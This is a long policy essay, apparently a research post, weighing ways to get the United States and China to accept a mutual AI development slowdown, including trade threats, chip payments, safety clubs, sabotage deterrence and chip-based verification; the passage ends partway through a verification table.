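The Chinese government has reasons beyond AI to reject second place. alesziegler, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to the official history of the "century of humiliation", in which foreign powers exploited a technologically backward China from the First Opium War until 1949. This history will make it hard for the government to agree to give up its chance to catch up. The government also has reason to believe it can catch up, because China was far behind in almost every technology in 1990 and is now at the front in many.

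Beijing also draws a discouraging lesson from arms control. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts a meeting there in which the American author mentioned that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build up their nuclear coordination. A Chinese participant answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, takes the opposite view of China's preferences, arguing that Beijing strongly favours international limits on AI because it is behind in the most important areas and intends to cheat. The institute expects the United States to obey any agreement because American courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese developers did not. It compares China to Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union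 in the Cold War. These cases show that governments can cheat on arms limits, but they are weak evidence about what Beijing intends now.

The two views are compatible. China could refuse a slowdown that inspectors can check and that freezes its position, yet welcome one that binds only the United States. If the think tank is right, Washington needs a threat only after China signs, to punish cheating. Economic pressure is better suited to punishing cheating than to getting China to sign.

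Nobody has tested whether China would refuse a mutual slowdown. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), but that is far less than a slowdown. Washington would lose little by asking before it threatens, and an offer on fair terms would show whether Beijing objects to slowing down or only to staying behind.

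### Whether trade is worth more to China than the race

In an interview with Lawfare, the political scientist Stephen Brooks and his co-author Ben Vagle, who also wrote the missile-gap essay, argue that China would suffer significantly more than the United States if it lost access to the American economy and those of its allies. The allies' participation is essential to this result, because Chinese companies shut out of one rich market will try to sell to the others.

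States rarely trade away what they consider vital to survival. China Focus argues that American pressure over the past decade left Beijing to choose between self-sufficiency and indefinite American dominance of advanced technology, and that Beijing chose self-sufficiency. Defying foreign pressure then became a source of legitimacy at home.

A mutual slowdown avoids part of this difficulty because the United States would accept the same limits. Beijing would then choose between keeping trade in a slower race and losing trade in a faster one. How well this works depends on how permanent the slowdown makes the American lead.

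Companies also find ways around broad restrictions. China Focus notes that the trade American measures tried to control in 2019 involved some 50,000 exporters. Foreign companies also resist leaving China. Between 2012 and 2022, 81 percent of the Japanese multinationals there took some step to reduce their risk, but no more than a fifth cut their ties. A threat aimed at a few inputs that China cannot replace would be easier to enforce than one aimed at trade in general.

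Washington already withholds many of those inputs, so it can no longer use them in a conditional threat. One exception is the maintenance of foreign chipmaking machines. Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, argues that continued servicing by American and allied companies is speeding up China's work on its own lithography tools, and that existing American rules already allow a response. Chiu focuses on denying China this servicing, but a president could also use those rules to make a threat and withdraw it without waiting for Congress. If Congress permanently bans servicing, Washington will lose this option.

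The best precedent for the proposal involved a much smaller demand. In 2015, the Obama administration signalled that it was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from hacked trade secrets. Shortly before Xi's state visit that September, Beijing sent a senior security official to negotiate, and the two presidents then announced that neither government would steal commercial secrets by hacking. Security firms saw fewer Chinese break-ins for a time, though some of the decline began before the deal. American officials later accused China of breaking its promise, and Elly Rostoum of CEPA says that whatever force the agreement had is now "pretty much gone". The threat probably helped to secure the promise, but it led to no lasting change in China's behaviour.

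### Whether Beijing would believe the threat

Throttling trade would also hurt the United States. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, Michael McFaul (2026), a former American ambassador to Russia, estimates that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost American companies more than $1 trillion in sales over ten years, and he therefore prefers selective limits. The loss comes to about $100 billion a year in an economy that produces roughly $30 trillion, so the country as a whole could bear it, but it would fall heavily on a few politically influential groups. In the autumn of 2025, American farmers were missing out on billions of dollars of soybean sales midway through their main selling season, according to a Reuters report quoted in ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. China Focus adds that Intel, Qualcomm, Broadcom and Marvell had all earned more in China than in the United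 States.

Beijing has also watched Washington back down. After the truce of 2025, the Trump administration did not impose new export controls or sanctions in response to Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the truce, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026). The administration then allowed sales of advanced chips "while getting little in return", in Burnham's words. It has given ground to American companies too. Bauerle Danzman (2026), in *A Strategy of Extraction*, reports that Trump wanted 20 percent of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales to China and settled for 15. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington would give up most of its restrictions in a deal.

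The main evidence on the other side is the timing of November's rule against renting chips to Chinese companies abroad. Rhodium Group points out that the administration issued it just days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen. A government that was simply afraid of China would have waited until after the meeting. But the rule did little immediate harm to American voters, while a cut in ordinary trade would hurt them right away.

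These doubts greatly increase the harm Washington must threaten. In the worked example, suppose China has a 20 percent chance of winning if both sides pause on terms that freeze the American lead. If C, the damage from losing control of AI, is 1, Beijing will pause only if it expects a penalty of at least 0.28 times the value of a safe win. Suppose also that Washington has an 80 percent chance of detecting racing. If Beijing thinks Washington is 60 percent likely to follow through, the threatened harm must be about 0.6 times the value of a safe win. If Beijing thinks the likelihood is 30 percent, the harm must be about 1.2 times that value.

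Washington could start with small trade restrictions, which are more credible threats because each costs the US little. But slow escalation gives the target time to find substitutes, as it did for Italy in 1935. A law that triggered the restrictions automatically would be more convincing than a president's promise, because farmers and chipmakers would have less chance to talk the government out of acting. It could also make the restrictions harder to lift, unless Congress wrote the conditions for lifting them into the same law.

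### Chinese retaliation

China could respond before American restrictions took effect. Jon Czin, a former CIA analyst interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Party Time! Jon Czin on US-China 2025 and 2026*, discusses a Chinese strategy of "escalate to de-escalate", in which Beijing uses its control over rare earths to quickly make a dispute more damaging, so that Washington looks for a way out.

Magnet shortages would hurt the United States sooner than most American measures would hurt China, so the strength of Goldstein and Salib's threat depends on how well the United States can endure the first few months. Stockpiling magnets and the scarcer metals would help more than making a larger threat, because it would let Washington hold out until Chinese exporters felt the loss of American and allied customers. Beijing would notice the stockpiling, however, and might act before it was complete. China has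 also responded to lesser measures. Roberts (2026) reports in *Trade War* that in August 2026, after new American restrictions on Chinese robots and power inverters, China announced limits on American access to its drones.

A trade threat can still work if China retaliates, because a trade war would hurt China too. But before considering a slowdown, Beijing may test how much economic harm Washington will accept.

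### Whether compliance would end the pressure

A country that gives in to a threat wants assurance that more demands won't follow. China has particular reason to worry because the United States already restricts its access to chips and describes staying ahead as a national goal. When Amodei called for pacing in September and also warned against Chinese dominance, Chinese state media denounced a "Cold War playbook". *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China's technology.

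Xi has accepted the goal of keeping AI under human control, but not its use to justify trade threats. In a July speech that Thorbecke quotes, he said the world must "ensure that AI is always under human control" and objected to "placing one country's security over that of others". A deal in which only China faced penalties would be exactly what he objected to.

Washington could make its promise more believable by publishing which restrictions it would lift and when. It could also slow its own developers first, a sacrifice that would be hard to fake. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a related strategy, in which the United States shows that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries. The paper recommends this for American security, because a rival that feels threatened may take extreme action whether or not the danger is real.

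According to alesziegler, existing chip controls make an equal deal less likely because they antagonise Chinese leaders and, if they work, widen the lead that the United States would have to give up. He suggests that this may be why the nuclear treaties of the Cold War came only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. Supporters of the controls can answer that Washington could offer to relax them as part of a deal, though Beijing has little reason to believe such an offer.

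### What terms would avoid permanent second place

The terms of a slowdown can partly replace a threat. The next table continues the example in which Washington would win 80 percent of the time if both sides made the same choice. It shows how large a penalty, as a share of the value of a safe win, Beijing would have to expect before it preferred to pause alongside Washington. The last column shows how bad Washington must think losing control would be before it also prefers a joint pause to racing alone.

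| Terms of the pause | Penalty at C = 1 | Penalty at C = 2 | Penalty at C = 3 | Washington pauses willingly if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American lead frozen | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.08 | C is above 0.2 |
| Gap narrows, and China's chance of winning rises to 35% | 0.13 | 0.03 | None | C is above 1.2 |
| Gap closes, and China's chance rises to 50% | None | None | None | C is above 2.2 |
| Lead frozen, but the loser receives a quarter of the prize | 0.08 | None | None | Always |

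If the gap closes, Beijing needs no threat to slow down, but Washington will give up its lead only if it greatly fears losing control. A narrowing gap is an intermediate case, but it creates a later problem that the table leaves out. Once China had drawn level, the figures for equal states would apply, and at C = 1 only an expected penalty above 0.13 would keep China from breaking the agreement it had already signed and racing alone.

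An equal ceiling is the simplest way to close the gap, because the country behind may continue until it reaches the level at which both must stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes something of this kind. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while everyone kept access to today's safe applications. alesziegler thinks a common ceiling is the only kind of pause China is likely to accept, but warns that it would require a lot of trust from the United States. The United States would have to pause development while China caught up, or cut its own capabilities to China's level.

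Equal ceilings on models would not make the two countries equal in AI, because the one with more chips could run more copies of the same model. The United States has at least six times as much compute as China. A second essay, Goldstein and Salib's *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), anticipates this problem and proposes that the two countries build the world's best AI lab together, take separate versions of its models, and split the compute for running them roughly equally. The leader can share a model at almost no cost because it is computer code, but dividing today's chips equally would require the United States to give up more than 40 percent of its capacity. The two countries could also reach an equal split by building most new data centres in China.

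In the same essay, Goldstein and Salib called AI disarmament a "nonstarter". A country that gives up missiles can spend the money on something better, but a country that gives up advanced AI also loses new medicines and economic growth. A temporary slowdown only delays those benefits, though the delay could be long. This is a reason to let both countries keep using and spreading existing AI while they slow the development of stronger models.

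Sharing the prize, as in the bottom row of the table, lowers the penalty that Beijing must expect without making Washington less willing to pause, but only because the example assumes that the winner loses nothing by sharing. That assumption is roughly true of medicines and scientific discoveries but false of military power, where one country's gain is largely the other's loss. A promise to share in the future also depends on the winner keeping its word, and by then the winner might be too strong for anyone to enforce the promise.

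### Keeping safety talks away from trade

Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, objects to linking trade and AI safety at all. She thinks the two governments should aim to understand each other's fears and precautions well enough that suspicion is no longer an excuse for racing. She wants safety talks kept separate from the economic contest, and writes that "Existential risks can't become bargaining chips." The American side has so far done much as she recommends, keeping chip controls out of the discussions in which Bessent proposed the incident alerts.

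She worries that if Washington attached a trade threat to its warnings about AI risks, Chinese officials would have reason to treat the warnings as a negotiating tactic. Those officials are taking the risks more seriously, and China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. In the example with a frozen lead, their distrust could easily do more harm than the threat does good, because a fall in Beijing's estimate of C from 3 to 1 raises the penalty it must expect from 0.08 to 0.28.

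Visibility does not guarantee a slowdown, because two governments that understand each other's fears can still race if each thinks the other will. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Thorbecke quotes, expects "self-interest" to drive decisions on safety, and trade is part of a country's self-interest. A reasonable compromise would be to keep technical exchanges and incident alerts unconditional, and to make any trade threat only in a separate negotiation over the slowdown. The separation would be imperfect, because China would still see the same American government behind both.

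### The oil embargo of 1941

The most serious objection to throttling trade is that it could start a war. In 1941, Japan had been fighting in China for four years and bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. Washington had already stopped selling it aviation fuel and scrap metal, but this had not changed Japan's policy. When Japan moved into southern Indochina in July, President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States. He had worried that a complete cutoff would drive Japan to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, and he seems to have meant to keep allowing some oil sales under licence. But officials did not release the frozen money Japan needed to pay for the oil, and within weeks the freeze had become a full embargo, which Britain and the Dutch joined.

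Japan had enough oil for less than two years of war. Its navy's leaders argued that if they were going to fight, they should do it before the oil ran out. The embargo did win one concession. In November, Japan offered to pull its troops out of southern Indochina in return for oil and an end to American interference in its war in China. Washington instead called for a complete withdrawal from Indochina and China. On 7 December, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and by the following March it had taken the Dutch East Indies.

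By the usual tests, this was strong economic pressure. Japan depended heavily on the oil, had no other seller and could see that the embargo was real. The embargo led to war because Japan's leaders considered the demand intolerable, their position was getting worse every month, and they could take the missing oil by force. Earlier that July, before the freeze, they had resolved to advance southwards even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. The embargo was not the only cause of the war, but the oil shortage gave them a deadline.

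China's position today differs from Japan's in ways that mostly reduce the danger. China produces much of its own energy, and its existing chips would keep working under an embargo. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, which make a deliberate attack on American forces far riskier than it looked to Japan. Most embargoes also do not end in war; the West restricted trade with the Soviet Union for decades without one. But if Chinese leaders came to believe that an American company was about to build superintelligence while sanctions held China back, they might conclude, as Japan's leaders did, that they had to act soon or never.

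### Taiwan

Trade threats are most likely to go wrong over Taiwan. Rhodium Group expects a "cornered" China to look for leverage over the United States, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. China could not simply seize TSMC's factories and run them, because they depend on foreign machines, parts and engineers. But stopping the factories would hurt the United States more than China if China had already lost access to their chips, and each restriction on that access reduces what China would lose. China could therefore see a blockade as a way to slow US AI development, even with no hope of capturing the factories.

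In 2025, Goldstein and Salib described a more general version of this danger, in which a country that falls behind in a race for decisive military technology has a strong incentive to attack the leader before it is too late. Their own proposal creates some of that incentive if the threat fails and Washington has to carry it out, because throttling would leave China poorer, angrier and perhaps further behind. They could reply that an uncontrolled race carries the same danger and would leave China behind without any offer of a truce. That reply is good only if the terms on offer are fair, because terms that froze the American lead would leave China in second place whether it accepted or refused.

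Using economic sanctions over AI would also leave fewer available to deter an attack on Taiwan. alesziegler argues that countries avoid aggression partly because they would become outcasts and face heavy limits on their trade, so imposing such limits on a country that has attacked nobody removes a reason for restraint. This argument overstates the problem for chip controls, which cover a small part of China's trade, but the problem would be serious if the US limited trade broadly. Brooks and Vagle similarly argue that breaking economic ties with China now would weaken American leverage later.

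The danger is lowest if Washington restricts trade in small steps, leaves most of it in place to threaten later, and keeps an acceptable deal on offer throughout. It should be especially careful with measures that cut China's compute sharply just as American developers approach recursive self-improvement. Those measures might do the most to slow China, but they would also come closest to putting it under the kind of deadline Japan faced.

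### Whether China could threaten the United States

China could make the same kind of threat. It could offer to keep exporting magnets and metals if the United States slowed its AI companies, and threaten to stop if it didn't. The broad export controls it announced in October 2025 provide a legal model, and Rao (2025), in *China's Turn to National Security Lawfare*, treats them as part of a legal arms race. China may also have some influence over American data centres, since Roberts reports that Washington was considering a ban on the Chinese components in them.

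In the worked example, such a threat could be small. A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning loses almost nothing from a pause that preserves its lead, so an expected penalty of less than 0.03 would be enough even if the leader did not fear losing control. If Beijing also demanded equality, the penalty at C = 1 would have to exceed 0.18.

American politics would make it harder for China to win a slowdown with a trade threat than one would expect from the economic costs alone. Opponents of AI regulation already say it helps China, and a slowdown under Chinese pressure would seem to prove them right. Members of Congress who favoured a slowdown for safety reasons might have to oppose one that China had demanded. An American threat would cause a similar problem for Chinese officials who want to slow down. Both governments therefore have a reason to make any such threat privately.

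Each country's trade threat would be more useful once both had agreed to slow down. China could answer an American breach by withholding magnets, and the United States could answer a Chinese one by closing its markets or halting service on chipmaking machines. Neither would then be asking the other to accept limits that it refused itself. The arrangement would become lopsided as new magnet factories opened outside China, because Beijing would lose its quickest way to punish a breach.

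## Other ways to combine pressure and reward

A government that wants a mutual slowdown can start without threatening trade. It could keep its chip controls and seek talks anyway, pay its rival to hold back, reserve chips and markets for countries that meet safety standards, or threaten to sabotage any project that goes too far. China would have to do very different things under these proposals, and for some of them it is unclear what the government would do if China refused.

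### Keeping the controls and pacing at home

The best-known plan is the one that Amodei published in September 2026. It has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, covering how it trains its models as well as the finished models. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and they report incidents. Some bank regulators already place supervisors inside banks in a similar way.
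2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They would need government support, because antitrust law may forbid competitors to agree on a slower pace.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, chiefly China, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Anthropic took the first step alone and has begun working with evaluators. The second step is further off. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) points out that the industry has yet to agree on whether a paced developer would limit the capability of its models, its computing power or the share of its resources that goes into new systems. The government would also have to want a slowdown, and President Trump has indicated that he doesn't.

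In his November sequel, Amodei outlines a law to support the second step. Its most specific rule is a waiting period, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve the next one. The period would initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the longer waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, even if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement. It would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day version would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are middle estimates from a model with a very wide range of outcomes.

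With a lead of four to eight months, the United States could probably accept delays of that size whatever China did. But both writers think safety needs more time than that. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, and Lifland thinks many years are necessary. Lifland concludes that the United States probably needs a deal with China. Amodei also wants a deal eventually, but in the meantime he would lengthen the US lead.

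In his September essay, Dario Amodei says that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over China. Shultz's *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026) quotes and attacks this passage. Amodei also asks Washington to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, and to crack down on smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his forecast that such measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

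### What China would gain by agreeing

Under this plan, China would have to slow its developers and let others check that it had. Washington would keep its export controls in place while it negotiated, so they would not be a punishment for refusing. American developers would slow down for a while even if China refused, but China's reward for agreeing would be a longer slowdown than the American lead alone allows.

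That is a weak offer to the country that is behind. As in the earlier example of unequal states, a wider American lead can make China less willing to pause, so the part of the plan that gives American developers more time also makes China less likely to sign. Goldstein and Salib's warning that China will not accept permanent second place applies fully here.

Chinese officials and researchers rejected Amodei's plan within two days. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Xiang Ligang told Global Times that Amodei was contradicting himself by calling for China's cooperation while trying to restrict its chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that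 Anthropic competes with Chinese open models, as *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports. A commercial motive gives Beijing an easy reason to dismiss the plan, though it doesn't make the plan wrong.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, whom Castillo and Chan interviewed, asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricts China's access to frontier compute. The two countries can still cooperate on small measures, such as warning each other about incidents, and Amodei told CBS News that they could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons. Neither measure would reduce China's compute, whereas a slowdown would deprive it of the chance to catch up.

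Anthropic is more hopeful, arguing that a secure American lead would make China more likely to engage on safety. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now runs the AI Policy Network, found some support for this in Beijing in the spring of 2026. He wrote in Townhall that his Chinese counterparts complained about export controls, limits on remote computing and blacklisted companies, always in that order, and then asked to talk about managing risk instead of competition. Beall concluded that the pressure was working. But his counterparts may have wanted those talks to get the controls lifted, in which case their interest would fade if the controls stayed.

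Evidence that AI is dangerous may do more than pressure to change Beijing's mind. Singer thinks Beijing's rejection of pacing reflects the current rivalry and may soften as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Amodei's plan could then succeed, but slowly and for reasons mostly unrelated to the American lead.

### Pausing before bargaining

Lifland would reverse the order. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a long mutual slowdown. If the talks failed and Chinese leaders seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while Washington looked for ways to slow China down.

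This plan gives China a better reason to agree than Amodei's does, because a refusal would end the American pause and bring new pressure. Its weakness is that negotiations can take years. The first American-Soviet talks on limiting nuclear arms opened in November 1969 and produced a signed agreement in May 1972. A pause of two and a half years would last several times as long as today's American lead, so Beijing could gain by dragging out the talks. A deadline would help, but Washington would still have to judge whether a slow Chinese answer was a refusal.

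### Reassurance and narrow deals

Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, and Grace Werner believe that China will build very powerful AI sooner or later, and that export controls have slowed it but cannot stop it. Their *America First Meets Safety First* (2025) therefore proposes that Washington keep competing while seeking safety commitments that each country can verify, probably by tracking the use of computing power. Washington would assure Beijing that it did not mean to use AI to undermine the Communist Party's rule, and would pay for work that benefits everyone, such as fixing flaws in widely used open-source software.

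Reassurance has some value to a government that fears for its survival. Brundage and Werner worry that if Chinese leaders saw American AI as a threat to their rule, they might cut corners on safety, pool the country's AI companies into one national project or even go to war. But statements are easy to make, and fixing software is a small sacrifice. Their proposal does not give China the chips it wants, so it may calm Chinese leaders without making a pause attractive to them.

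Beall's version is more competitive. Beall (2025) testified to a House committee that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived", and that a deal might be possible if the two countries could verify it. By May 2026, writing in Townhall, he had settled on a "competition floor". The United States would compete as hard as it could above the floor and tighten its export controls, while the two countries would coordinate below it on two dangers, the use of AI as a weapon and AI that escapes control. He asked the two presidents only for one sentence in a joint statement and a named official on each side to build the arrangement.

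Small demands have a better record than large ones, and a safety floor would require little of either government. But the floor is hard to separate from the competition above it, because that competition produces the systems the floor is meant to guard against. If one of those systems turned out to be uncontrollable, a named official could warn the other side, but the floor would not have given anyone more time to make the system safe.

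### Paying China to hold back

A more direct reward would be chips in return for a slowdown. Washington has not tried this. When it allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200, it asked for a share of the revenue but did not ask Chinese developers for restraint, so the sales are little evidence of whether a conditional offer would work.

Chips are an attractive reward because they would address China's complaint about being in second place, but they are dangerous because they would also shrink the American lead. The United States has about six times as much compute as China, and a delivery that doubled China's stock would reduce that to three times. The ratio would stay at three if Beijing took the chips and then resumed racing. Under Parrack's rule that research speed grows with the square root of compute, the American speed advantage would fall from about 2.4 times to 1.7.

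Suppliers of nuclear technology have made this mistake before. Canada gave India a research reactor as foreign aid, and the United States provided heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use both for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974, and neither supplier could take the plutonium back.

Paying in instalments reduces the risk, but only while enough of the reward is still to come. Suppose Beijing would gain 0.28 of the value of a safe win by breaking a pause that froze the American lead, as it would in the worked example when C, the damage from losing control of AI, is 1. If Washington has an 80 percent chance of catching it and then stops paying, the remaining payments must be worth more than

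0.28 / 0.8 = 0.35

If a package worth 0.70 were split into ten equal payments, only 0.35 would be left after five, and after six, Beijing would do better by cheating. The payments therefore have to continue for as long as Beijing is meant to show restraint.

The 1994 deal between the United States and North Korea included a reward of this kind. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for yearly shipments of heavy fuel oil and a promise of two modern reactors. It burned the oil and needed more, so the Americans always had something left to withhold. The freeze lasted eight years, and inspectors verified it. It collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, which the inspectors had not been monitoring. By then the reactors were years behind schedule, and they were never finished.

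For AI, the closest thing to fuel oil is rented computing power, because the American owner of a data centre can switch it off. But a model trained on rented chips still exists after the rental ends, so access would be safest if limited to running existing models. Even this limit would leave a loophole, since the same chips could run AI agents that do research.

An offer can also encourage racing before anyone signs an agreement. If Washington would pay more to halt a strong Chinese programme than a weak one, Beijing gains by strengthening its programme first. Other countries might start programmes in the hope of a payment. Washington could limit this by basing the reward on each country's compute on a date before the talks began. But it would need reliable figures, and nobody has a complete count of China's chips.

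Beijing may also value the chips less than Washington expects, as its cool response to the H20's return suggests. The reward would have to be generous to make up for the risk that American politicians could withdraw it at any time.

### Clubs that reserve chips and markets for members

The rewards could also come from a group of countries. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposes a club led by the United States and its allies. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits widely (especially with countries that would otherwise miss out), and stopping outsiders from undercutting those efforts. The club's power would come mainly from its control of the chip supply. The name refers to Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s that offered countries civilian nuclear technology while trying to keep them from building weapons.

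*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, develops the idea in more detail. A new international organisation would set minimum standards and certify jurisdictions whose rules and enforcement met them. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from any jurisdiction that failed, and could also refuse to sell it chips and other inputs. Aviation already works somewhat like this. An international body audits how governments supervise their airlines, and the United States blocks new flights by airlines from countries whose supervision is inadequate.

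Membership would depend on a country's conduct rather than its alliances, so China could qualify without changing its political system. A country that refused to join would face economic costs in every member's market at once. Joining would also look less like surrender to Washington than giving in to an American trade threat would, because the rules would apply to every country.

The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. It barred members from trading the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed outside. China and India stayed out at first but joined in the early 1990s, after the members had agreed to create a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined. The trade ban and the fund seem to have worked together, but the demand was much easier to meet. Industry was already developing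 substitutes, and no government thought the chemicals would decide the balance of power.

For AI, it is hard to decide how much the import ban should cover. Nearly every factory will soon use AI, so a literal ban on goods made with it would stop almost all trade with an uncertified country. Roughly a third of China's exports go to the United States, the European Union, Japan and South Korea, and a ban on that scale would be as painful for them to carry out as throttling trade. A ban on AI services alone would be more credible but would do China much less harm.

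A club that left China out could reproduce the race. If its rules slowed members down, China would catch up, and members would have to choose between relaxing the rules and tightening the chip embargo. The embargo is already in place, so it would give China little reason to join unless members offered to lift it. The threat of exclusion would be strongest against countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, which depend on American chips and have few alternatives. Bringing those countries in would have some value, because it would stop developers from moving to places with lax rules, but it would not get the US and China to slow down.

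The United States would also have to meet the standards itself. Its leading developers have accepted voluntary national commitments, but Congress has not made frontier safety standards binding, so a strict certifier would probably reject it today. The Trager scheme covers only civilian AI, so a government could avoid it by moving a project into the military.

### Threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, rely on a different threat, sabotage. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) argues that great powers will sabotage a rival's project, if they have to, before it produces an AI that could dominate them. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think the great powers are already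 in it.

A state would start with spying, then covertly damage training runs through means such as insiders or hacking. If that failed, it could openly attack data centres or their power supply with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, missiles. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make these steps clear to one another in advance and to build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would combine the threat with efforts to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to build up domestic chip production.

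Both countries can make this threat, so it does not require China to accept second place. Sabotage also directly reduces a racer's chance of winning. In the equal-states example at C = 1, a state gets 0.63 by racing alone and 0.50 if both pause. If sabotage would simply end the racer's bid, a success rate of only about 21 percent would be enough to make racing unattractive.

That result depends on a clear red line. If a nervous rival might also sabotage a state that is keeping the pause, with a one-in-ten chance of success, holding back is worth only 0.45. The threat against racing then needs a 29 percent chance of success. Hendrycks and his co-authors focus on a bid for dominance, and especially on AI that improves itself without human help. But Amodei, in a passage Lifland quotes, describes self-improvement as a broad spectrum. A spy would have trouble telling where a company stood on it,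 and even people inside the company might disagree.

A determined state could also protect its project from sabotage by burying its data centres, disconnecting them from outside networks, spreading the work over many sites and keeping spare copies of the model. Past attacks on nuclear programmes mostly delayed them. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret weapons programme. Delay might be enough if the two countries used it to negotiate, but sabotage alone would not solve the problem of how to control a superintelligence.

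The threat may also be weakest for the side that needs it most. China would want to stop an American company that was pulling ahead, but the best American models are much better at hacking than the Chinese model Kimi K3. As the gap grew, American systems might also become better at defending themselves. Beijing would then have to rely on insiders or missiles, or look for a target outside the United States, such as Taiwan's chip factories.

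Under mutual assured destruction, each side threatened to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and neither had to strike as long as the other held back. Under MAIM, a country may have to strike first, on incomplete intelligence, at a project whose owners say it is harmless. Economic pressure is slower and less certain to affect the project, but a government can withdraw a tariff it imposed by mistake.

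China would lose least by refusing the approaches in the first and third rows below, the two that keep chip controls in place whatever it does.

| Approach | Who would have to do what | Threat or reward for China | If China refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep controls and pace at home | American developers slow down within their lead; China joins later | A longer American slowdown | Controls stay, and American pacing stops when the lead runs out |
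| Pause first, then bargain | The United States stops research; both then accept a long slowdown | An immediate American pause | The United States resumes and tries to slow China |
| Reassurance or a narrow deal | Both accept safety commitments on shared dangers | Less fear of attack and fewer accidents | Competition continues |
| Chips for restraint | China slows down; the United States supplies compute | Chips or rented compute | China gets no extra compute |
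| Safety club | Every member regulates its developers | Chips and market access, or exclusion | China loses markets and stays under the chip embargo |
| Sabotage | Neither side makes a bid for dominance | Attacks on its projects | China risks losing the project, and both risk war |

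## Checking and enforcing an agreement

Pressure or rewards might get both governments to sign an agreement to slow down, but signing does not remove the temptation to cheat. A government that does not greatly fear catastrophe still does better by racing while the other keeps its word. A government that signed only to escape a trade threat may be especially tempted, because it never wanted the limits and no longer faces the threat. A more fearful government would rather comply as long as the other does, but it can't be sure the other feels the same way. Both governments therefore need to be able to detect a secret programme and respond before it succeeds.

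### What inspectors could check

The basic method for checking an AI agreement comes from nuclear treaties. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how states declare how much nuclear material they have and where they keep it, and international inspectors then take measurements and watch the sites. An AI agreement would apply this method to chips instead of uranium. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes compute as one of the most promising things to verify, partly because frontier AI depends on it.

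*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) groups ten methods by how much cooperation they require. A country can use satellites without permission, but it needs permission to send inspectors and a further agreement to put monitoring devices in chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher et al., 2025), inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if countries let them into data centres. Devices that report a chip's location would reduce the need for visits, but Scher and colleagues expect versions that can withstand tampering by a capable state to take another two to five years to develop.

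| What to check | How | What might escape |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips | Sales records, counts on site, cameras | Smuggled chips and small clusters |
| New chips | Inspectors in chip factories, tracking to the data centre | Output from an undeclared factory |
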